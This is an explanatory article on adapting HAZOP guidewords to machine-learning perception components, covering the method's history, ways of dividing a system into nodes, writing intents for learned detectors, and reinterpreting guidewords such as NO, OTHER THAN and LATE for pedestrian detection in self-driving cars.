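# HAZOP guidewords for machine-learning components

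## What a HAZOP is and what changes when a component is learned

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured way of finding what could go wrong with a design. A team states what each part of the design is supposed to do. It then combines short prompts called guidewords, such as NO, MORE and LATE, with the properties of that part, and asks whether each combination could happen, what would cause it, and what would result. Chemical engineers devised the method for plants in which liquids and gases run through pipes. Engineers have since applied it to railways and software and, more recently, to components whose behaviour comes from training on data.

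The study looks for hazards and operability problems. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. An operability problem stops the system from running as it should, for example by spoiling a batch of product. The method is qualitative. It produces a list of what could go wrong and why, and analysts use other techniques to calculate any probabilities.

### Origins in the chemical industry

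HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) traces it to 1964, when ICI's Heavy Organic Chemicals Division examined the design of a new phenol plant (other accounts give 1963). Process plants were growing quickly, and some of the new ones were hard to start. One para-xylene plant took about three years to reach full capacity. A vinyl acetate plant never reached it, and ICI abandoned the plant within six months of first starting it.

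Three people studied the phenol design three days a week for four months. They started with critical examination, a technique for finding alternatives to each step of a process. Partway through, they began looking for deviations instead, meaning ways the plant could depart from its designers' intent. Every later version of the method also looks for deviations. Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial of the developed method on a boiler plant in 1968.

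H. G. Lawley published the first paper on the method now called HAZOP in 1974. Demand for training rose after the disaster at the Flixborough chemical works that same year. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*, an entry in a French engineering reference work, lists three later guides: ICI's in 1976, the Chemical Industries Association's in 1977, and another in 1981. Trevor Kletz, ICI's safety adviser from 1968 to 1982, published revised course notes in 1983, the first formal publication to use the name HAZOP.

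### The team, the nodes and the worksheet

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of five to eight people. For a new chemical plant, the team could include an independent chairperson, the mechanical, process, electrical and instrument engineers responsible for the design, and the manager who will run the plant. At least one member needs the authority to approve design changes, including expensive ones. Someone other than the chairperson should take the minutes. The Department advises half-day sessions because the work becomes tedious. Crawley warns that a team can become fatigued in less than five minutes, and that the leader should then stop, even in the middle of a node.

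A node is a part of the system that the team examines on its own, such as one pipeline with the vessels at each end. The team marks the nodes on a drawing of the plant's pipes and instruments. Each node has a design intent, which is what it is supposed to do, and parameters, which are the properties that matter to that intent, such as flow, pressure, temperature and level. A guideword joined to a parameter gives a deviation. For each deviation, the team fills in a row of the worksheet with the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action needed, along with the name of the person responsible for that action.

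The team meets to find problems and leaves hard ones for someone to solve afterwards. Many teams write down only the rows that need attention. The Department accepts this but wants existing safeguards recorded even where no action follows, so that nobody later removes one without knowing its purpose.

### One row worked in full

The Department's guidelines include a study of an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from used solvent. A gas furnace heats oil, and a pump circulates the hot oil to a reboiler, a heat exchanger that boils the kerosene in a distillation column. A controller measures the temperature in the column and opens or closes the furnace's gas valve to keep that temperature steady.

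| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Hot-oil circuit: furnace, circulation pump and pipework |
| Design intent | Hot oil carries heat from the furnace to the reboiler |
| Parameter and guideword | Flow, NO |
| Deviation | No hot oil circulates |
| Cause | The circulation pump fails |
| Consequences | The reboiler loses its heat; the controller opens the gas valve further; the furnace temperature rises |
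| Safeguards | None in the design |
| Action | Fit a flow sensor with an alarm that shuts off the furnace's gas (instrument engineer) |

The Department's worksheet lists this row under low flow, although a failed pump stops the oil altogether and the recommendation covers loss of flow.

When the pump stops, the column cools. The controller detects the falling temperature and, as designed, lets in more gas, which heats a furnace with no moving oil to carry the heat away. An engineer who checked only the pump or only the controller could easily miss this. The row's action works even for causes nobody thought of, because a flow sensor detects a blocked pipe or a closed valve as readily as a stopped pump.

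The same deviation can have quite different consequences in another system. In the US Department of Energy's *Example HAZOP Study for the Cooling Water Chlorination System* (2004), no flow caused by pump failure means that no chlorine reaches the cooling tower.

### The eleven guidewords

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61882, the international standard for HAZOP. The current edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), gives seven basic guidewords and four more for time and sequence. The meanings below follow the standard, and the examples show what each word might suggest in a chemical plant.

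| Guideword | Standard meaning | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| NO (or NOT) | Complete negation of the design intent | No forward flow |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | Pressure too high |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Temperature too low |
| AS WELL AS | Qualitative modification or increase | Impurities arrive with the product |
| PART OF | Qualitative modification or decrease | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
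| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the design intent | Liquid flows backwards |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | The wrong material is in the pipe |
| EARLY | Relative to clock time | Cooling starts too soon |
| LATE | Relative to clock time | Cooling starts too late |
| BEFORE | Relating to order or sequence | Heating starts before the vessel is full |
| AFTER | Relating to order or sequence | The stirrer starts after a reaction that needed it |

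EARLY and LATE refer to clock time, while BEFORE and AFTER refer to the order of steps, so a whole sequence can run an hour late with every step in order. The New South Wales guidelines use "quantitative" for AS WELL AS and PART OF, where the standard has "qualitative". The standard's wording makes better sense because MORE and LESS already cover changes of amount.

Guidewords and parameters form a grid, and many of its cells are empty. The grid in Borrelli's *HAZOP* (2015) covers thirteen process parameters. Temperature has only two entries, high and low, because REVERSE TEMPERATURE describes nothing that could happen. IEC expects the study leader to choose the useful combinations in advance. Crawley points out that reading out every pairing by rote dulls the discussion. He advises the leader to ask what would happen if a particular pump tripped or valve closed, and then what else could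 stop the flow.

### What IEC 61882 asks of a study

*Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, summarises the four stages of a study under the standard. The organisation first defines the scope, the objectives and everyone's role. It then plans the study, collects the documents and decides on the guidewords. In the third stage the team carries out the examination, and in the fourth it documents the results and follows up the actions.

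IEC calls a node a "part" and a parameter a "property", but the procedure is the one described above. A trained and experienced leader runs the study with specialists from several disciplines. The team may apply all the guidewords to one property before moving to the next, or apply one guideword to all the properties before moving to the next guideword; in principle the results are the same. The team may add guidewords if it fixes them before the examination begins. The properties have to cover every aspect of the design intent, and the guidewords every possible deviation. This is a demanding condition, and no team can prove it has met it.

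The standard makes an accurate and complete description of the system a prerequisite, and the value of the study depends on it. The description should include foreseeable misuse, and the team should consider abnormal conditions such as extreme weather. The completed study has to match the final design, and the organisation should review it regularly in case the design intent or the hazards have changed. IEC reserves the name HAZOP for studies that use guidewords in this way, so a "checklist HAZOP" falls outside the standard.

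### From pipes to data flows

By about 1990, computers controlled many chemical plants, and safety engineers had begun adapting HAZOP to them. The New South Wales Department of Planning describes a 1989 proposal by Pitblado and colleagues for a three-tier study, with a conventional HAZOP followed by one for the computer systems and then one for human factors. Each tier had its own guidewords. The second tier became known as a computer HAZOP, or CHAZOP.

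In such a study, information moves between the nodes. IEC allows for this by counting data and software as "material" and by letting an individual signal serve as a part. In the refinery, a team could examine the temperature signal from the column to the controller. NO means that no reading arrives, MORE that the reading is higher than the true temperature, and LATE that the controller is acting on an old value. REVERSE has no obvious meaning for a temperature reading, so the team would have to define one or drop the guideword. Some software variants of the method, such as SHARD, use a shorter list of guidewords.

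Computers also brought causes of failure that are rare in pipework. The Department gives the example of a single input/output card whose failure cuts off several control and information channels at once. A safety function may sit idle for years, so a fault in it stays hidden until the function is needed. The function may also meet a specification that is itself inadequate.

### What a learned component is

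A learned component gets its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. To build a detector that finds pedestrians in images from a car's camera, for example, developers collect many images, called the training data, and people mark where the pedestrians are in each one. These marks are called labels.

The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Machine-learning engineers also call them parameters, but they are different from the parameters of a HAZOP. During training, an algorithm feeds an image to the model, compares the output with the label and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over the whole data set, usually many times. The developers then hold the weights fixed and test the model on labelled images that they kept out of training.

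In use, the model receives an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1. The software that receives this list usually keeps only the boxes that score above some threshold. The score is also a learned output, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the detector is right nine times out of ten unless the developers have checked that it is.

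A detector of this kind can report something that is not there (a false positive) or fail to report something that is there (a false negative). Suppose that a real pedestrian at dusk scores 0.45 and a figure on a poster scores 0.55. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector reports the poster and misses the pedestrian. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes it report both, and raising it to 0.6 makes it report neither. No threshold gets both right, because the poster scores higher than the pedestrian. Either error can cause harm, since the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian or may be hit from behind after braking hard for a poster.

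### Three difficulties for the method

A HAZOP measures deviations against a design intent, and for a learned component nobody has written that intent down in full. In the refinery, the feed valve has a set flow rate, so everyone can agree on what "more flow" means. The developers of the pedestrian detector can write that it shall report every pedestrian within 50 metres, but they cannot write down which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian, so they leave that to the labelled examples. The people who labelled the images decided whether a person on a scooter or someone half hidden behind a van counts as a pedestrian, image by image and perhaps inconsistently. Where the training data contain no such case, nobody decided. IEC wants the study leader to ascertain that the design intent is accurate and correct before the study proceeds, but leaves its verification outside the study, and for a learned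 component that verification is a large piece of work.

A learned component can also be wrong when nothing is broken. The refinery row starts from a dead pump, whereas the detector can miss a pedestrian even when the lens is clean, the processor works and the program runs as written. Ordinary software has such faults too, but an engineer can usually trace one to a few lines of code and correct them. A missed pedestrian results from the combined effect of all the weights, so the team may have little to enter in the causes column.

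Chemical plants have a milder version of the problem, and HAZOP has not always caught it. Crawley recalls a drain valve in a refrigeration system whose spring was stronger than the pressure that should have opened it. The valve was intact and matched its specification, but no oil could ever drain through it. The study missed the flaw because the symbol on the drawing didn't show the type of valve.

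Crawley also gives a rough argument for why a HAZOP usually catches the problems it should. Some problems come up at least twice, under different combinations of guideword and parameter. If the team misses a problem with probability F each time, it misses it both times with probability F², so a one-in-ten chance of a miss becomes one in a hundred. This assumes that the two misses are independent, which they are not when the flaw is invisible on the drawing, because then every combination fails for the same reason. A block diagram shows a learned model only as a named box, which gives no more information about flaws in the model than the valve symbol did about flaws in the valve.

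The remaining difficulty is that many of the causes of failure lie in development. Pumps stop and valves jam while a plant is running, and an alarm can alert the operator. If the detector misses people at night because the training set held few night images, the cause was in place months before the car was driven. Such a fault is a latent hazard, which cannot hurt anyone directly but can contribute to a hazard later. Plant engineers know of such causes, and the New South Wales guidelines list inadequate specification and ill-considered software changes among them. But a study that takes its nodes only from the running system has no row for examining how people collected and labelled the images.

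Development may also continue after delivery. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that repeated HAZOPs of the same plant tend to find fewer significant problems after two or three rounds, and recommends that mature plants look instead for the small changes that have accumulated since the last study. Retraining a detector, by contrast, can change all its weights at once without changing the block diagram the team worked from.

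## Dividing the system into nodes and stating the intent of each

The study team first decides where to divide the system into nodes. In a chemical plant, they can place most of the divisions from the drawing, because pipes and vessels have visible ends. They could divide a self-driving car in several different ways. The nodes could be the car's computing components, the path that light takes to the camera, or the steps by which developers built the pedestrian detector. The choice limits what the team can find, because they apply guidewords only to the parameters of nodes.

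### Cutting at the world model

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors measure properties of the surroundings, such as air pressure, and the system derives others from them, such as altitude. The measured and derived properties form the world model. The system uses this model to choose an action and then carries it out. The action changes the surroundings, and the cycle begins again.

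Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, treat sensing and understanding as one unit and examine the world model where it passes to decision-making. They chose this point because decision-making has nothing to check the world model against, so it has to treat the model as true. If a pedestrian is missing from the world model, a fault-free decision algorithm can still drive the car at them.

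Their term for this is a "hazardous internal system state", in which the system's model of its surroundings or of itself (for example, whether its brakes are working) differs significantly from reality. The definition needs the word "significantly" because every world model is slightly wrong. Signals take time to arrive and to process, and sensors have limited resolution. At 60 km/h a car covers 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second, so a world model that old puts a stationary object ahead 1.7 metres too far away. Whether that error matters depends on the task, and somebody has to set a tolerance.

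Molloy and McDermid divide a driving system into five layers to choose the level of detail. The examples below come from their breakdown of an automated lane-keeping system.

| Layer | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A complete feature available to the driver | Forward collision warning |
| Behavioural capability | An ability that the service needs | Tracking objects ahead |
| Function | The data processing that the capability needs | Finding an object's relative velocity |
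| Implementation | The hardware and software that carry out the function | Radar detection |
| Data source | The unit that supplies the data | Forward-looking radar |

Molloy and McDermid place their study between behavioural capabilities and functions. The parameters at this level are quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, whichever sensor supplies them, so an analysis can carry over from one car to another. They compare this with civil aviation, where engineers keep lists of known hazards for standard capabilities and extend them for new designs. The Airbus A380's actively steered landing gear, for instance, adds the hazard of landing with the wheels out of line.

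The disadvantage shows in the causes column of Molloy and McDermid's camera worksheets, which repeats a few stock phrases. One of them, "Incorrect interpretation of Camera data", has to cover almost everything that can be wrong with the learned model. They advise applying the method after the designers have chosen the sensors and the type of model, but their example assumes no particular design.

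This division into nodes leaves out some problems. A car can make a bad decision from a perfect world model, and McDermid and colleagues leave such decisions to a separate analysis. Molloy and McDermid also examine one type of sensor at a time, so their worksheets do not cover a failure that affects the camera and the lidar (a laser scanner) together. They assume that somebody has already analysed the hazards of the whole vehicle, and they look for the causes of those hazards in perception.

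### Following the light

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) divides a generic computer-vision system along the flow of information. At the start, the scene contains all the information the task requires. Light carries it to the camera, the camera turns it into digital data, and an algorithm interprets the data. Information can be lost or distorted at every transition.

This gives seven nodes, which Zendel and colleagues call locations: light sources, the medium (such as air or water), the single object, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Groups of objects form a separate node because light can pass between objects before it reaches the camera, and one object can hide another.

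The team records each problem under the location where it first occurs, even if its effect appears only in the algorithm's output. This keeps the team from attributing every missed pedestrian to the algorithm. Fog belongs to the medium, whose parameters include transparency and particles. A shiny surface belongs to the object, and too short an exposure belongs to the electronics. Four of the seven locations lie outside the camera and computer, so the study covers conditions that nobody designed and that involve no broken parts.

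The model ends at the algorithm's output and contains no vehicle that could brake or collide, so Zendel and colleagues use "hazard" for anything that makes the output worse, a broader meaning than "a state that can lead to harm". The algorithm is a single location in the model, and training has no location, so a team could record that fog hides pedestrians but would have nowhere to record that the training images contained no fog.

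Because the model is generic, its users have to state the intent and domain of their own task before they use the resulting checklist. The intent is the goal, and the domain is the conditions in which the algorithm should work. In their example, Zendel and colleagues defined the intent as matching the pixels in a pair of images from two fixed cameras, which allows software to calculate distances. They defined the domain as rooms and roads, including in snow, fog and rain. They also assumed greyscale images, perfectly synchronised cameras and no use of earlier frames. These definitions and assumptions meant that their experts could discard more than half of the checklist as irrelevant.

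### Adding development and the inside of the model

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a method that adds nodes for the work of building the model and for the model's internal parts. The paper lists eleven nodes on three levels for an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and docks by itself, using a camera and YOLO, a neural network that detects objects.

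| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inside the model | Feature extracting; object detection |

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how far each training step shifts the weights. Localisation is an odd entry at the lifecycle level, because the vehicle works out positions while it is running.

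At the system level, a team can record misclassification as a cause of a crash. But some remedies concern how the developers trained the model, and training has a node at the lifecycle level, not the system level. A wrong label, for example, lowers the accuracy of the model's predictions, which Qi and colleagues class as a latent hazard.

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. Qi and colleagues make every layer a node if the model has up to five layers. For a larger model such as YOLO, they group the layers into functional blocks and make each block a node.

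These inner nodes are hard to study because nobody can state their intent precisely. The intent of a feature-extracting block is to extract useful features, but training determined which features those are, and no engineer can say what numbers the block should produce for a given image. The team can usually tell that the block has gone wrong only from the model's final output, which they could have examined without dividing the model into nodes.

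### Comparing the cuts and deciding when to stop

Suppose the car fails to see a pedestrian in fog. At the world model, the deviation is a pedestrian missing from the list of objects, and the consequence is that the car does not brake. Along the path of light, the deviation is a medium less transparent than expected. In the lifecycle, the deviation is a collection of training images with too little fog. All three descriptions are correct, and they lead to different actions: slowing down when the sensors detect fog, adding foggy scenes to the tests, and collecting more images.

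| Cut | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| World model (Molloy and McDermid) | How a wrong report can lead to dangerous driving | Why the learned model was wrong; bad decisions from a correct world model |
| Path of light (Zendel and colleagues) | Conditions in the scene and the camera that spoil the image | Effects on the vehicle; faults in the training data |
| Development and model (Qi and colleagues) | Faults in data, labels and settings | The full range of difficult scenes, because the surroundings are not a node |

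A team that has to start with one cut should choose the one at the world model, because only that cut, of the three, is designed to trace a perception error to what the vehicle does. The team can then use the other cuts to explain the causes that the first study leaves vague.

Dividing a system in more detail does not always make the study more useful. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins describes a study of a lane-centring system that applied seven guidewords to 24 component functions and identified 113 malfunctions from the 168 combinations. Hawkins points out that the team learns more from such a study about components than about the behaviour of the vehicle.

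Qi and colleagues assume that problems are easier to mitigate at the higher levels, so they work downwards and let a team leave out the inside of the model if it has found and mitigated all the hazards at the other levels. Since no team can know that it has found them all, a more practical rule is to go down a level when nobody can act on an entry in the causes column, and to stop at any node whose intent nobody can state. For example, "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" is too vague to act on, so the team should go down to data collection and labelling, where somebody can add night images or correct labels. It will seldom need to go further, into the layers of the network.

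### Writing an intent for a learned function

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, give an example of a conventional requirement: whenever the camera can see the lane markings, the lane detector must pass the positions it has found to the lane tracker. They object that it leaves out performance, robustness and the dependence on data. A simpler flaw is that it doesn't require those positions to match the actual markings, so a detector that passes on wrong positions still satisfies it.

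A usable intent specifies the ground truth (the account of reality against which the team compares the output), a tolerance, the operating conditions and a time limit. "The detector shall reliably detect pedestrians" specifies none of these, so the team cannot say whether a pedestrian first reported at 30 metres is late, or whether a position error of one metre is a deviation.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) provides most of these for a self-driving car approaching a crossing in a town.

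| Element | Bad intent | Good intent |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Not stated | Every pedestrian who is really on the crossing or within 1 metre of it |
| Tolerance | "Reliably" | Position within 50 cm; no more than one miss in any five consecutive frames |
| Operating conditions | Not stated | UK roads in daylight, in varying weather |
| Time limit | Not stated | From the moment the car is 50 metres from the crossing |

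With the good intent, LATE means that the detector first reports the pedestrian when the car is less than 50 metres away. A position error of 80 centimetres is a deviation, while one of 30 centimetres is within the tolerance. The team can also use the tolerance to define "significantly" in the definition of a hazardous internal system state.

During testing, labels stand in for the ground truth, so the intent depends on the labelling rules. Gauerhof and colleagues require each box to enclose the whole pedestrian and to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so. They also require a correct label for every pedestrian in the data. If the labeller and the detector both miss the same pedestrian, the test will show no error. The team would still need rules for borderline cases, such as a person on a scooter.

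A tolerance needs to state the period it covers. Gauerhof and colleagues ask that the detector miss an object in no more than one in five frames, but do not say over what period. Their camera takes 30 frames per second, so a limit measured over one second would allow six misses in a row. They explain that the next component ignores changes that last a single frame, which fits the stricter wording in the table. Five frames last a sixth of a second, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

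The team should also recalculate any time limit it borrows. Gauerhof and colleagues derive the 50 metres from a car braking comfortably from 60 km/h at roughly 20 km/h per second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and covers 25 metres. Stopping in 50 metres corresponds to half that rate, 10 km/h per second. Either one of the figures is wrong or the extra 25 metres are an unstated margin.

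Their requirements concern missed pedestrians. They note that the car should also not stop unnecessarily, but leave this out of their example. A complete intent would also set a limit on false reports, so that the team can check them against it.

The right tolerance depends on the rest of the system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) allows less demanding requirements for a learned component when a component without machine learning backs it up. It also tells developers to account for any human supervisor, including people's tendency to trust automation too much. If the designers later remove a backup radar, the team should reconsider the detector's intent even though the detector has not changed.

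Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a fuller format for requirements on learned components, with fields for the context, the condition, the metric, the acceptance criteria, the number of inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence. In their example, the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Because a HAZOP is qualitative, the team can define a deviation using the distance and the number of frames, without the failure probability. The team also needs the frame rate, since 143 frames last almost five seconds at 30 frames per second but less than one and a half at 100.

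### Running the analysis scenario by scenario

The same error can be harmless in one situation and fatal in another. Shahbeigi and colleagues give the example of a car failing to detect a pedestrian, who may be in little danger on the pavement but could die if they are in the car's path. Hawkins follows ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, in defining a hazardous event as a hazard combined with an operational situation. So many situations can arise on an open road that McDermid and colleagues think it is realistic to identify hazards only one scenario at a time. The team then has to show that it has chosen enough scenarios.

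Molloy and McDermid describe each scenario with nine fields taken from Guiochet's 2016 method for studying how people and robots interact. The entries below apply these fields to the pedestrian crossing.

| Field | What it records | Entry for the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Primary environment | The context, such as the type of road | Urban road with a pedestrian crossing |
| Goal in context | What the system should achieve | Stop for anyone who is crossing |
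| Scope | Restrictions, such as weather | UK roads in daylight, in varying weather |
| Pre-conditions | What must already be true | A pedestrian is on the crossing |
| Success end conditions | The result of correct behaviour | The car stops before the crossing |
| Failed end conditions | Hazards from the earlier vehicle-level analysis | The car enters the crossing while the pedestrian is on it |
| Actors | The systems and people involved | The car and the pedestrian |
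| Trigger | What starts the scenario | The car approaches at up to 60 km/h |
| Description | The sequence of actions that should follow | Detect the pedestrian, decide to stop, brake |

Molloy and McDermid intend the scope field for conditions such as weather, but they leave it empty in their examples. Their lane-centring scenario is also weak because one of its pre-conditions, that the car is on a "recognised" road with lane markings, assumes that perception has already succeeded. Pre-conditions should describe the real road, so that a failure to recognise it counts as a deviation.

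Their worksheets then divide each deviation into motorway, main road and urban street situations. This is useful where the consequences differ. A car that mistakes extra ground for road may drive onto the hard shoulder on a motorway, but into a cycle lane or onto the pavement in a town. In many other rows, the entries for main roads and urban streets are only ditto marks, so the division adds nothing. Weather, which affects a camera far more than the type of road does, appears only among the causes.

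Each further division multiplies the number of combinations to consider. Molloy and McDermid's lane-centring study has six parameters, ten guidewords and three situations, which would make 180 combinations if the team considered them all. They keep the number down by choosing a suitable level for the functions and by noting when a guideword repeats an earlier result, as LESS may do after NO. They also expect to need a column for operating modes, because an error in the relative velocity of the vehicle ahead has different effects depending on whether the car is pulling away from a standstill or holding its speed. Hawkins describes choosing the right level of detail for scenarios as an open challenge. A reasonable approach is to divide a scenario only where the consequence or the required action would change.

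## Applying the classic guidewords to what a perception component reports

Once the world model is the node and has a written intent, the team can apply the guidewords. A deviation is any difference between the world model and the real surroundings that exceeds the tolerance stated in the intent.

Molloy and McDermid started from the classic guidewords for this node instead of SHARD, the shorter list for software, because they thought SHARD assumes simple data, such as a single number, whereas camera images are rich and complex. They kept nine of the eleven classic guidewords, dropped BEFORE and AFTER, and added INTERMITTENT. They based the guidewords' new meanings on reported failures of perception systems, mostly in cars.

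| Guideword | Meaning for perception | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The system fails to identify a relevant element of the scene | Share of real objects missed |
| MORE | It identifies more elements than are relevant | Surplus objects per image |
| LESS | It identifies fewer elements than are relevant | Shortfall in the number of objects per image |
| AS WELL AS | It identifies an element that is not there | False reports per hour, and how long each lasts |
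| PART OF | It fails to identify an element that is there | Share of an object's true area left out |
| OTHER THAN | It gives an element the wrong class | Table of true classes against reported classes |
| REVERSE | It gives a value the wrong sign | Share of moving objects reported as moving the opposite way |
| EARLY | It identifies an object earlier than safe behaviour requires | Unnecessary responses per hour |
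| LATE | It identifies an object later than safe behaviour requires | Delay after the last safe moment |
| INTERMITTENT | An element comes and goes between images, or its class changes | Class changes per object; longest gap |

The measures are common ones for testing detectors and do not come from Molloy and McDermid. Using them requires labelled recordings and a rule for matching each reported object to a real one. A usual rule is intersection over union, the area that the reported and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Testers often accept a match at 0.5 or above. A box of the right size that is a third of its width too far to one side scores exactly 0.5. At a threshold of 0.6, the same box counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false report. The team should therefore choose the threshold to suit the tolerance in the intent.

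### NO, LESS and PART OF

For the guideword NO, Molloy and McDermid use an image of a pedestrian crossing from Gauerhof and colleagues' study. The detector finds some of the pedestrians but misses three, one partly hidden by another pedestrian and two partly hidden by trees. Molloy and McDermid suggest that the car's behaviour is arguably still safe, because the detector has found the pedestrian most exposed to risk. That is true only for the moment of the image. If the car waits for the pedestrian it has detected and then moves off, it may hit the one walking behind.

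An object can be missing from the world model because the system didn't detect it, or because the system detected it, failed to classify it and then rejected it. Both are NO in the worksheet, but the remedies differ. In the second case, the developers may only need to change what the system does with objects it cannot classify.

The usual measure is the fraction of real objects that the detector misses. The team should also calculate it separately for difficult cases. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them half hidden. If the detector misses 10 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950, it misses 2% of all pedestrians but 20% of the half-hidden ones.

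LESS means that the component misses several objects. For example, a detector reports three people when five cross in a group. The team can measure this as the difference between the real number and the reported number.

In the table, PART OF means almost the same as NO. In their lane-centring worksheets, however, Molloy and McDermid use PART OF for cases where the system recognises only part of the road as drivable. This meaning is more useful and closer to IEC's "qualitative decrease". A realistic example is a detector that draws a box around the cab of a lorry but leaves out the trailer. A car that steers to pass close behind the cab would hit the trailer. The measure of this error is the share of the lorry outside the box.

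### MORE and AS WELL AS

The example of MORE is an aviation system that detects the painted centre lines of runways and taxiways to help aircraft land and manoeuvre in bad weather. In one image, it detected the joins between the concrete slabs as well as the yellow lines. Reflections in glass buildings can similarly add copies of real objects to what a car's perception system detects. A team can count the surplus objects in each image, but for lines, measuring length may be better because one long false line is more likely to mislead a pilot than several short ones.

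Molloy and McDermid illustrate AS WELL AS with a Tesla whose display shows a cloud formation as a truck crossing the road. They compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces and other patterns where there are none. They think the error is unlikely to be hazardous, because the false truck will disappear as the car moves on.

The hazard from a falsely reported truck depends on how long the report lasts and what the car does in the meantime. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a report that lasts one second slows it by 25 km/h, and the driver behind has no reason to expect it. The team therefore needs to know how long false reports last and how many place an object in the car's path, as well as how many occur per hour.

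### Reducing the five guidewords to two

These five guidewords overlap heavily. The three missed pedestrians at the crossing fit NO because relevant elements are missing, LESS because several are missing, and PART OF because the missing elements are really there. Molloy and McDermid use the image for both NO and PART OF. The concrete joins fit MORE because there are several, while a single join would fit AS WELL AS.

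Molloy and McDermid acknowledge the overlap and suggest that, with experience, analysts might reduce the five to "false negative" and "false positive". They add that MORE and LESS may still be useful for errors in counting objects of the same class, and leave the question to future work.

The reduction would lose little in testing. If the testers match the reported objects against the real ones, the reported number equals the real number plus the false positives minus the false negatives, so those two figures give any counting error. They can't be worked out from the counting error alone, though. If five pedestrians are crossing and the detector misses one but reports a signpost as a pedestrian, it has made two errors and the count is still correct.

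The loss is greater in the meeting, where the guidewords are meant to prompt ideas. "False negative" suggests that the system misses a cyclist and the car does not brake. LESS also suggests a case where two cyclists ride close together and the system reports only one. The car gives way to the first cyclist and then pulls out in front of the second. A team thinking about a single missed object may never consider this case, because the car brakes correctly for the first cyclist.

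A more serious loss concerns quantities, because a distance, unlike an object, cannot be a false negative. In their cruise-control worksheets, Molloy and McDermid apply MORE and LESS to the distance and relative velocity of the vehicle ahead. If the reported distance is more than the real one, the car gets too close. If it is less, the car leaves a gap and another vehicle cuts in. Their definitions of MORE and LESS mention only the number of elements, so a reader could easily conclude that two terms would replace all five guidewords. A team that used only those two terms would have no prompt to consider a wrong distance, speed or curvature.

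The reduction makes sense for the presence of single objects, but the team should keep MORE and LESS for counts and quantities, and PART OF for objects the system reports incompletely.

### OTHER THAN and REVERSE

OTHER THAN covers misclassification, such as reporting a pedestrian as a static object. Molloy and McDermid give the example of a Tesla that displayed the moon as an amber traffic light. The car could slow down, depending on how far away the system estimated the light to be, and a driver behind who could see no traffic light might run into it.

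In both the moon and cloud examples, the system mistook something in the sky, which it should have ignored, for something on the road. Yet one appears under OTHER THAN and the other under AS WELL AS. Such cases would stay together if OTHER THAN applied only when the intent requires the system to report the real object, and AS WELL AS applied when it does not. Both examples would then be AS WELL AS. This rule also matches how testers count errors. Nobody labels the moon in a driving data set, so a test would record the amber light as a false positive.

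To measure OTHER THAN, testers use a confusion matrix, a table with the true classes in the rows and the reported classes in the columns. The team should look at individual cells, because overall accuracy counts all errors equally. Reporting a van as a lorry hardly matters, but if the system reports a pedestrian as a static object, the car may assume that the pedestrian will not move.

Molloy and McDermid use REVERSE for a change of sign, because data do not flow from the computer back to the camera. In their example, a pedestrian is walking towards the car but the system reports them as walking away.

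A reversed velocity is most likely with slow objects. If a pedestrian approaches at 1 metre per second and the system's estimate is wrong by 1.5 metres per second, the pedestrian may appear to be moving away at half a metre per second. The same error would not change the sign for a car travelling at 15 metres per second. Testers can count the moving objects whose velocity has the wrong sign, but they should leave out objects that are almost stationary, for which the sign means little. Some reversed values are physically impossible, such as a negative distance from a forward-facing sensor, and a simple check can reject them. A reversed velocity looks plausible, so the software has to compare it with the object's earlier positions.

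### EARLY, LATE and INTERMITTENT

Identifying an object early is usually good, but Molloy and McDermid's definition of EARLY, read literally, covers every object that the system finds with time to spare. The guideword matters because, as they add, early identification may trigger an unnecessary response. In their worksheets, an early collision warning has no harmful consequence because the driver responds in time, whereas early emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. A realistic case is a car that brakes for a distant pedestrian who is walking towards the kerb and then turns away. The team can count these unnecessary responses per hour.

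For LATE, the intent sets the deadline, such as the 50 metres in the pedestrian-crossing example. Testers can record the distance at which the detector first reports each pedestrian, and should examine the worst cases as well as the average. If a detector reports 99 pedestrians at 60 metres and one at 10 metres, the average of 59.5 metres meets the deadline even though one detection was late.

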